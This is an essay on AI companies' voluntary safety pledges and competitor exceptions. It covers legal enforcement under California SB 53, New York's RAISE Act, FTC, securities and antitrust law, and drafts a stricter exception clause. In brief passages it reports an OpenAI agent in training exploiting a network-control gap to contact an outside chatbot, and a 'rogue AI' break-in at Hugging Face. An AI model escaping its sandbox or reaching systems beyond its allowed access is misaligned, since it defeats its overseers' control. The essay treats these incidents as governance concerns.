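ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay. One day's trading does not prove that the delay did no financial harm, and investors may have been reacting to rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Still, the rise weakens the common argument that investors will punish any company that slows down alone.

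### How much did the delay achieve?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for companies so close together. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed Amodei's essay but gave a very different estimate, using a model of how quickly AI might automate its own development from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works. In that model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

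Amodei was describing how long Anthropic's next model would be delayed, while Lifland was describing how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. Researchers can keep improving their methods while pretraining is on hold, so a later model may start from a better design. Pausing one stage of development therefore achieves much less if the others continue, although Lifland's estimate depends on an uncertain model of future progress.

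Lifland expected the 14-day wait to have a larger effect, even though it is shorter. Lifland estimated that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The delays add up because each new model starts helping to develop its successor later. Amodei's essay proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

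Some readers doubted that the pretraining delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a deception. Anthropic's records could be used to settle the question, as MRC's drilling schedule was in Texas. If a plan from before the decision shows pretraining starting in November, the delay was real. The embedded evaluators might have access to such a plan, but the public does not.

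Other critics objected to the strategy behind the measures. Amodei defends what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company shows that responsible practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy them. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's standards are still "woefully inadequate", and that its pursuit of superintelligence encourages other companies to race too. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, rather than just slow down, to allow time to negotiate an international agreement with China.

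Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, but that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He wants legislation to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and to let the government block dangerous training and releases. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested a federal body could decide when a pause is necessary, a decision that Anthropic's own policy leaves to the company.

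The essay also contains a promise with no competitor exception. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, but writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Taken literally, this is stricter than Anthropic's written policy, because the company would have to stop even if careless rivals carried on. But the promise depends on what Anthropic believes, which outsiders cannot observe. In the same sentence, Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, so a company that began to doubt its safety methods would still have a reason to continue.

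## Can anyone hold a company to the terms of its exception?

Parts of a voluntary pledge can become legally binding. California and New York have passed laws that require large AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, and laws against deception cover what a company tells its customers and investors. A broad exception protects the company under the state laws because it leaves little to violate, but under deception law an exception protects the company only if people were likely to notice it.

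### The California and New York laws

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each of these developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, such as capability thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside evaluators. The law does not set a minimum level of protection, so each company chooses its own promises but is then legally required to keep them.

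New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The table compares California's law with that version, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Illinois has also enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

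| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| What the framework must contain | How the company "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how the company "handles" the same ten |
| Material changes | Publish the new version and reasons within 30 days | The same |
| Who can sue over a broken framework | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |
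| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |

Both legislatures reduced the penalties before settling on these amounts. An analysis by the California Assembly shows a cut from $10 million to $1 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York originally planned $10 million and $30 million. Gallagher notes that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, it took in $1 million every 26 minutes. Neither law defines what counts as one violation, so an attorney general could perhaps count one failure several times, but even a hundred maximum penalties in California would have equaled less than two days of revenue. A company might worry more about the lawsuit itself, because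 a court could order it to hand over internal documents, as courts did in the merger cases.

California does not appear to have brought a public case under SB 53 by early December 2026, although the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law also did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face that July. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A month after the break-in, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

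Federal law could also end these duties. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks.

### Why a company would file a vague framework

Suppose a company could publish either of two frameworks. Under the first, it withholds any model that crosses a threshold until an outside laboratory confirms that the safeguards work. Under the second, it applies whatever safeguards it considers appropriate, taking account of what competitors do. Releasing a model that crosses the threshold without the laboratory's confirmation would break the first framework but probably not the second. Both could satisfy California's duty to publish, and the law doesn't reward choosing the first, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the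 second or add a broad exception to the first.

Vague wording can also weaken protection for employees. SB 53 protects safety staff who report that their company has violated the law, which includes breaking the company's own framework. If the framework allows almost anything, an employee who objects to a release may have no violation to report. To be protected, they would then need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed "a specific and substantial danger" to the public.

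New York's requirement to describe safeguards "in detail" may help, since a clause that lets a company depart from its safeguards "where appropriate" gives hardly any detail. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also make rules to implement the act. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out such laws, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. The report defends the basic approach because companies have much of the relevant expertise and nobody yet knows which rules will work, but it says government bodies should verify what companies claim.

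SB 53 does restrict one argument from marginal risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could already find in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A company can therefore point to a textbook but not to a rival's chatbot. This rule determines which risks the framework must address, but it does not stop a company from writing a framework that relaxes safeguards when a rival is careless.

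The rule on changes is equally lenient. A company has to publish a material change and its reasons within 30 days of making it, so it could amend its framework, release a model the next day and publish the change and its reasons weeks later. An attorney general might argue that the company was still bound by the version on its website, because the law requires it to follow a published framework, but the text does not settle this.

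### Two documents at each company

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would make companies "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks", and cited its RSP as an example of existing practice. But shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the new requirements. Anthropic said this document explained how it tested for dangerous capabilities and approached mitigations, and that much of it came from practices it had followed for years. Gallagher considers it much thinner than the RSP because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. She calls the result a "dual-track system" in which only the vaguer promises are enforceable.

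The separation between Anthropic's RSP and its legal compliance framework made little difference when the company withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026. Even if the RSP had been the legal framework, SB 53 would have required only a new version and a justification within 30 days, and Anthropic published both at once. The separation would have mattered if Anthropic had left the promise in the RSP and then broken it. The attorney general could have sought a penalty if the promise had been in the compliance framework, but would have needed a different legal basis if it was only in the RSP.

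OpenAI created a similar division in May 2026. It now designates its Frontier Governance Framework for California's law, while OpenAI (2026) says that its Preparedness Framework still governs its overall approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". A critic who finds that OpenAI broke a promise in the Preparedness Framework would therefore have to show that the company also broke the Governance Framework. OpenAI could not easily dismiss every such argument, because the Governance Framework states that the two documents together describe the company's practices, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs deployment.

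OpenAI's competitor exception appears only in its voluntary document, but the legal one gives OpenAI so much discretion that it hardly needs an exception. OpenAI gives no number for the "acceptable levels" of risk that limit deployment. Whether a model has crossed a threshold depends partly on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, but it does not promise to do so every time. The baseline for biological weapons is firmer because it is based on the tools available in 2021, which a careless rival's new model cannot change.

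Companies have a reasonable case for keeping two documents. If every ambitious promise became enforceable, they would probably make fewer of them, just as governments promise less in trade agreements that have no escape clause. A voluntary framework lets a company try an untested safeguard without risking a lawsuit if it fails. But this case holds only if readers know which document is binding. A company that advertises the strict document while filing the loose one gets credit for promises that no state will enforce.

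SB 53 still partly covers the voluntary documents, because it also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. If Anthropic said it was applying a safeguard from its RSP when it knew it was not, the attorney general could sue over the statement. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and a sincere promise does not become false when the company later changes its mind.

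### Can a rival's model be the baseline in Europe?

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary too, but companies sign it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach those duties up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the limit would be $600 million, six hundred times California's maximum for one violation.

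Signatories to the code must decide in advance what level of systemic risk is acceptable and hold back a model that exceeds it. The code lets them do less testing if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. METR's (2025) template framework, which is based on the code, has a separate section for this comparison, and OpenAI uses the comparison as one reason for not updating a model's safety report.

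A competitor's model could in principle serve as the reference, but only if its own risks are acceptable and the company knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. Companies seldom know that much about a rival's closed model. More importantly, this comparison works in the opposite direction to OpenAI's exception, because the reference model must be safe, which rules out a careless rival's model.

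The code leaves each company to write and justify its own definition of acceptable risk, so a company could still try to make that definition depend on how careless its rivals are. The Commission, which has the power to fine, would then have to decide whether the justification was good enough. No AI company's voluntary pledge requires an outside body with that power to consider its exception.

### When a safety promise deceives customers

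Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a policy the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The agency does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive. Only the FTC can sue under this section, but most states have similar laws, and many of those let customers sue.

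The FTC has often applied the rule to voluntary privacy policies, which resemble safety pledges. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading courses. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent, but it rented the information to marketers and then rewrote the policy to allow this. The FTC alleged that the original promise was deceptive, and that applying the new policy to information the company had already collected was unfair. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. The case suggests that a company may rewrite a promise for the future but not for people who have already relied on it. That would be a stricter rule than the one the English judge applied to Moderna's patent pledge.

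Deception law is also stricter about where a company puts its exception. Under the 1983 policy, fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading headline. Anthropic's 2025 policy had its competitor exception in a footnote. If Anthropic had used that exception, the FTC could have asked whether an ordinary customer would have known about it. Anthropic would have had a better defence if the exception had been prominent.

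Materiality is the main obstacle to such a case, since the FTC would need evidence that customers chose a company partly because of its safety promises. A privacy policy protects customers' own information, but a promise to guard against biological weapons mostly protects people who never buy the product. Safety promises are more likely to influence a bank or hospital than someone paying for a chatbot. General claims such as "safety is our priority" are even harder to challenge because courts treat them as puffery, meaning praise too vague for anyone to rely on.

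A company can be sued over a promise it made outside an advertisement. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held 4–3 that Nike's press releases and letters defending conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, and so fall under the state's false advertising law. Nike later settled. California voters have since restricted such lawsuits to people who have lost money or property, and a member of the public endangered by an unsafe model usually hasn't lost either.

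### When a safety promise misleads investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026 and listed its shares the following month, so investors can now sue if they lose money because of a materially false or misleading statement. For most statements, they have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, but the company can be liable even for an innocent mistake in the documents used to sell new shares.

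Courts dismiss many of these claims because the promise was only an aspiration. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 after an inquiry found that he had broken the company's published code of ethics. Shareholders sued, but in 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California called such a code "inherently aspirational". The court reasoned that nobody could reasonably read the code as a guarantee that every employee would comply, and that treating it as one would turn any misconduct at a company with a code of ethics into securities fraud.

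Specific factual claims, however, can support a lawsuit. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, investors said the company had misled them about safety, partly by publishing false accident rates. A federal judge let their case continue, and it settled for $265 million. An AI company's statement that it "takes safety seriously" would resemble Hewlett-Packard's code, while a statement that it had tested every model before release would resemble Massey's accident rates. Qualifiers such as "where appropriate" make a promise more like the code, so investors learn less from it and have a harder time suing over it.

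Many statements in safety reports are opinions, such as a company's belief that a model's risk is acceptable. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not false just because it proves wrong, but that it can mislead if the company omits important facts about how it formed the opinion. A company could be liable if it told investors that a rival's weaker safeguards justified lowering its own, but did not mention that its outside evaluator disagreed.

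When Moderna said its position on patents was neither a promise nor a guarantee, it was using a legal protection for predictions that American law does not extend to initial public offerings. Anthropic therefore could not use that protection for predictions in the documents for its own offering, although courts may still protect a prediction that comes with specific warnings. It can use the protection for predictions in later announcements about its RSP.

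Companies also cannot safely describe a risk as hypothetical once it has happened. In 2021, the same appeals court allowed a case against Google's parent company to continue because the company had warned that security flaws might harm its business when it allegedly already knew of a serious one. This may help explain why, after only a week, Anthropic revised its warning to investors about accelerating AI research. Securities law may therefore have prompted a safety disclosure that the RSP had not.

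In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also thought the company was understating its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A month later, Anthropic delayed pretraining without waiting for its rivals. A change of plan does not show the earlier statement was false. But a listed company has reasons to disclose that it may or may not slow down, and a pledge with a clear exception does this better than an absolute promise.

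Investors are poorly placed to enforce a safety pledge because they can recover only their own losses. If a company breaks its pledge and its shares rise after it releases a profitable model, investors have lost nothing. They are likely to sue only after an accident or a scandal has lowered the share price.

### When matching a rival becomes an illegal agreement

Antitrust law limits how companies can make promises that depend on competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not apply to a company's independent decisions, even if they depend on what rivals do. OpenAI can therefore announce that it may relax a safeguard if a competitor lacks one, and Anthropic can promise to match careful competitors. If the two agreed that neither would release a model before March, that would be an agreement to restrict output, which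 courts usually treat as illegal.

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, mostly on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for industry-wide cooperation and leaders of the other three publicly agreed with him. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. No court appears to have ruled on the claim by early December.

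The plaintiffs have to show that the companies agreed, not just that they behaved similarly. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court said that a complaint must contain facts suggesting an agreement, because rivals often respond to the same conditions in the same way. Public statements of support within hours of each other are stronger evidence of an agreement than silence. But a company that says the industry should slow down has not promised to do so, and Amodei was still asking for permission to hold the discussions in which companies might make such promises.

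A conditional public statement can lead to regulatory action even if no competitor accepts its terms. In 2004 an executive of Valassis, which printed newspaper advertising inserts, told analysts on a public call that the company would stop chasing its only rival's customers if the rival left Valassis's customers alone, and would otherwise return to a price war. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. An AI company that says "we will delay our next model if our competitors delay theirs" comes closer to such an invitation than one that explains when it will keep its own safeguards.

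The companies could answer that they want to protect the public, not to raise prices. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers had agreed not to bid against each other on price, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that competitors cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. That reasoning would be a problem for a general agreement to slow down. A shared test for biological weapons would be easier to defend, because companies could still compete on everything else and courts usually weigh the benefits of a safety standard against its effects on competition.

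Asking a government for rules is much safer, because antitrust law generally does not punish companies for petitioning the state, even together. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but said it need not take part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work. The two positions are compatible if each company improves and discloses its own safeguards, since that requires no agreement between companies, but Altman's approach would not protect a joint decision to slow down.

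Regulators could also issue guidance on which conversations they do not intend to challenge, instead of granting a formal exemption. Subscribers could still sue, because a regulator's promise not to act does not bind private plaintiffs.

That gap matters because private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case receive three times their losses. If an illegal slowdown cost 10 million subscribers $1 a month each for a year, the companies would owe $360 million. In California, a company that broke its own safety framework would owe at most $1 million per violation. The subscribers may well fail to prove an agreement or a loss, but a company's lawyers would still have more reason to worry about agreeing with competitors to slow down than about breaking the company's own framework.

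Antitrust law also makes competitor exceptions harder to use properly. A company needs information about a rival's unreleased models to confirm that the rival's safeguards are weaker. If rivals exchange this information directly, they may be accused of coordinating their launches. A shared evaluator could reduce this risk by reporting only whether each company met a stated standard. Each company would then have to decide for itself what to do.

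## What would a credible exception say?

OpenAI's 2025 competitor exception has a sensible structure. OpenAI must confirm that a rival is careless, stay more protective than that rival and tell the public. But the clause has no dates or amounts, and no outsider takes part in the decision. A stricter version could keep the structure and fill these gaps. The numbers in the version below are illustrative.

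### The trigger and the evidence

OpenAI's wording applies if a rival might "develop or release" a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. A stricter clause could begin:

> OpenAI may use this exception only if another developer has released a model that reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons or for cybersecurity. It may relax only safeguards against misuse in the same area, and only on models below the Critical threshold. It will not consider rivals' weaker safeguards in any other decision about its own.

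This wording omits "develop" because a model that stays inside a rival's laboratory gives outside criminals little help unless they steal it. It excludes Critical models because OpenAI itself warns that biological capability at that level could cause millions of deaths, with few safeguards available to society. It also excludes AI self-improvement because a second uncontrolled model adds its own risk. The last sentence prevents OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group from considering rivals' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, which it can currently do.

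> The evidence must include tests in which the released model gives evaluators dangerous help that OpenAI's safeguards would block. Benchmark scores, press reports and a lack of information about the other developer's safeguards are not enough. If serious doubt remains, OpenAI keeps its safeguards.

OpenAI tests its own models for dangerous abilities using versions that almost never refuse, but it cannot do that with a rival's closed model. If the rival's public version gives dangerous help in a test, that is evidence of both the ability and weak safeguards, although experts must still judge whether the help would let a novice make a weapon. OpenAI already resolves doubt in favour of caution when its monitors raise a serious alarm during training. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier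 AI training* (September 2026) also argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A developer should need at least as much evidence to lower a safeguard.

> Before any rival triggers this exception, OpenAI will publish a numerical limit on how much it may add to the risk of severe harm. The risk added by every use of the exception counts towards the same limit.

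A credible exception would replace the word "meaningfully" with an estimate of the added risk. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An added one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that kills 5,000 people amounts to five expected deaths, and nobody can tell from "meaningfully" whether that is too many. Any estimate will be rough, but critics can dispute it.

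### Who confirms it

> An outside evaluator must confirm that the evidence and the estimate of added risk meet these terms. OpenAI will name the eligible evaluators in advance and pay the same fee whatever they conclude. If one evaluator refuses to confirm this, OpenAI may not ask another about the same model for 90 days.

The waiting period prevents OpenAI from asking one evaluator after another until it gets a favourable answer. If each of three evaluators has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly confirming the trigger, a company that can ask all three has a 27 percent chance of getting at least one wrong confirmation.

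METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, provides a precedent for outside approval. Under the template, a governance board and a third-party organisation must both approve the argument that a model is safe before a company uses it, if the model can greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI also has some of the necessary procedures in its protocols for embedded assessments, which cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

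### Which safeguards may fall, and how far

> OpenAI may relax only refusals and filters. The share of dangerous test requests that get through may rise by no more than half, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's.

OpenAI's standard for High models is vague, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues, so a limit on any reduction in safeguards needs a measured starting point. Under its framework, OpenAI is supposed to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, which would provide one. The clause counts failures because they show the danger more clearly than successes do. If a filter blocks 96 percent of dangerous requests, OpenAI could let that fall to 94 percent. A drop of six percentage points, to 90 percent, would let through two and a half times as many dangerous requests as before.

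> While the exception applies, OpenAI will offer the relaxed version only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Its staff will review every flagged request in the affected area within a day.

OpenAI's framework describes three ways to stop malicious users: making the model refuse, catching misuse through monitoring, and limiting access to trusted people. If the company weakens the first, it can strengthen the other two, which also makes the exception more burdensome to invoke. The company could still benefit from weakening refusals, since filters can block legitimate biologists as well as terrorists.

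### Notice, expiry and return

> OpenAI will warn the other developer and the government as soon as an evaluator confirms the fault. At least 14 days before relaxing a safeguard, it will publish which safeguard it will relax, in which area, by how much and until what date. It will state that it is about to provide less protection than it promised. It will name the other model once the other developer has fixed the fault or the exception has ended.

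The private warning comes first because the public is better off if the rival fixes its model than if a second weak model is released. Waiting to name the model avoids telling terrorists which one to use. The evaluator should also be free to publish its own conclusion. Under OpenAI's current policy on disclosing safety incidents, if staff disagree about whether to publish, the internal Safety Advisory Group decides, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

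> The exception lapses after 60 days unless an evaluator repeats the tests and confirms it again. OpenAI will restore its old safeguards within seven days of the lapse, or of a repair by the other developer, unless an evaluator finds that the repair does not work. OpenAI will announce when it has restored them.

Sixty days is short enough to catch most changes in a rival's products. Seven days should be enough to switch a known filter back on. According to the same Japanese report, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a gap in the company's network controls on 20 September to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, and added blocks in two independent layers. METR's template gives a developer six months when a model it used as a safety reference loses that status. But the developer may need that time for a full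 risk assessment, whereas OpenAI would be returning to safeguards it had already assessed.

> OpenAI may only tighten this exception, and the thresholds and tests on which it depends, from the day OpenAI asks for outside tests until 90 days after it restores its safeguards. At any other time, a looser version takes effect after 90 days' notice.

A credible exception would bar a company from responding to an evaluator's refusal by rewriting the test. OpenAI could otherwise do this, since it calls its Preparedness Framework a "living document" and expects to keep updating it.

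### How METR's wording compares

The wording METR suggested in 2023 would allow a larger step than OpenAI's clause does, because a company could keep making its models more capable after its policy had called for a pause. To use the exception, the company must believe that its rivals' scaling is too dangerous, exhaust the alternatives, and admit to its staff, board and state authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe. It must also be clear that the catastrophic risks are "immediate (not future hypothetical)" and come partly from the company's own systems.

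METR leaves the main decisions to the company. The exception depends on what the company itself believes, and nobody outside has to agree that it has exhausted the alternatives. A company may continue only "in some scenarios", but METR does not specify them. The wording sets no end date, does not limit how much risk the company may add and does not require it to inform the general public. METR says the company should be "accountable for the decision to proceed" without saying to whom. METR's broader advice fills some of these gaps. METR wants outsiders to be able to verify that a company is following its policy, and does not want changes to the policy to be rushed or opaque.

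METR's wording would require a franker admission than OpenAI's. A company would have to say that its conduct is unsafe, while OpenAI has to acknowledge only an "adjustment", which sounds harmless. The stricter clause also requires an admission, but an easier one, that the company is providing less protection than it promised. A company knows when this is true, even if it honestly can't tell whether the risk is unacceptable, as Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests showed can happen.

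### A rival's unsafe release

Suppose a rival releases a model on 1 March 2027 that can help novices make known biological weapons and has safeguards that are easy to evade. OpenAI has an equally capable model with full safeguards. OpenAI's staff find the weakness in the rival's safeguards after a week, outside tests take three weeks, and the rival fixes the weakness after two months.

| Date | 2025 clause: what OpenAI may do | 2025 clause: what outsiders see | Stricter clause: what OpenAI may do | Stricter clause: what outsiders see |
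|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March: the rival releases its model | Test the rival's model | Nothing | Ask for outside tests | Only the evaluator knows of the request |
| 8 March: OpenAI's staff find the fault | Lower its safeguards to just above the rival's, if it judges that the added risk is not meaningful | An acknowledgement, and information showing that OpenAI is still more protective | Nothing yet | No change |
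| 22 March: outside tests confirm the fault | Keep the lower safeguards | Nothing new from OpenAI | Give 14 days' notice | The public sees the planned change and its end date; the rival and the government learn of the fault |
| 5 April: the notice period ends | Keep the lower safeguards | Nothing new | Relax its filters within the limit, for checked users | The change starts on the announced date |
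| 1 May: the rival fixes the fault | Keep safeguards below their old level, if they still exceed the rival's | Any announcement by the rival | Start restoring its safeguards | OpenAI names the rival's model |
| 8 May: the deadline for restoring safeguards | The same as on 1 May | Nothing new | Return to its full safeguards | OpenAI announces the return |

By 8 May, OpenAI could have had lower safeguards for 61 days under the 2025 clause, with no date set for restoring them. Under the stricter clause, it would have lowered them for at most 33 days, by less and for fewer people.

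The 2025 clause does offer some protection after 1 May. OpenAI must "keep" its safeguards more protective than the rival's, so it might have to raise them again once the rival has improved. But the clause sets no deadline, and OpenAI only has to exceed the rival's improved safeguards, which could still be much weaker than the ones OpenAI had before.

The difference would be greater if OpenAI's staff had made a mistake and the outside tests found on 22 March that the rival's safeguards worked. Under the 2025 clause, OpenAI might already have provided weaker protection for two weeks, and without outside tests the mistake could have gone unnoticed. Under the stricter clause, OpenAI's safeguards would never have changed.

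METR's wording would probably not help a company on any of these dates. One faulty release does not show that scaling across the whole field is unacceptably dangerous, and a company that has not yet tried a private warning has not exhausted the alternatives.

### What the stricter wording costs

OpenAI would have to wait 35 days after the rival's release before relaxing anything. If the rival fixed its fault on 1 April, OpenAI could never use the exception. The public loses little from this delay because the safeguards stay in place. But OpenAI may lose customers, and legitimate researchers face the stricter filters for longer.

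Public notice could also help attackers. Even a notice that doesn't name the rival would reveal that some recently released model has weak biological safeguards, and an attacker could try the few likely candidates one by one. The 2025 clause has the same problem, since OpenAI must share information comparing its protection with the rival's. If the finding is too dangerous to publish in any form, OpenAI should keep its safeguards until the rival has fixed the fault. If OpenAI relaxed them in secret, the public couldn't tell whether it was keeping its pledge.

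Dependence on evaluators is harder to fix. Few organisations can test a model for biological dangers, and some may have worked for both companies or be busy when OpenAI needs them. METR's template lets a developer proceed without outside evaluators if it searched early and found no qualified ones. That is reasonable for routine testing, but here it would let the company decide for itself, and the company could make a half-hearted search. A government testing institute would be a better substitute. If none is willing, OpenAI would not be able to use the exception.

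The biggest drawback of offering only these terms is that a company may decide to make no pledge at all. Suppose a pledge with the stricter clause would prevent 10 units of expected harm and one with a looser clause would prevent 5. If the company is 90 percent likely to accept the looser clause, offering it prevents 4.5 units on average. Offering only the stricter clause is better if the company is more than 45 percent likely to accept it. A company can exaggerate its reluctance to get the looser clause, so negotiators should look at what it has already accepted elsewhere.

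### When to accept a looser clause

A looser clause is better if the company would otherwise refuse to make the pledge, and if the looser pledge would still change what the company does. The outside evaluator's veto is then probably the first term to give up, because it constrains the company most. The evaluator could instead publish its opinion during the 14 days' notice. The company could go ahead against that opinion, but the end date and the limit on reductions would still apply.

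Looser terms also make sense if the rival has published its model's weights. Nobody can recall the copies, so a repair to the official version changes little, and repeating the tests every 60 days would waste scarce evaluators' time. A yearly review might be enough. METR's template goes further on theft, exempting a developer from the weight-security requirements for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption has no notice requirement or expiry date. A thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than one available for free, but the comparison has to cover the dangerous ability itself, since a model can be weaker overall and still more capable in virology.

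A third case is a new danger for which nobody has a reliable test. No evaluator could confirm the trigger to the standard in the stricter clause, so a company could not use an exception on those terms. It might reasonably ask to rely on expert judgment until better tests exist. It should then accept a shorter period, perhaps 30 days, and a smaller permitted reduction, because it is more likely to be wrong without a reliable test. For dangers that could kill thousands of people, having no exception until a test exists would be safer.
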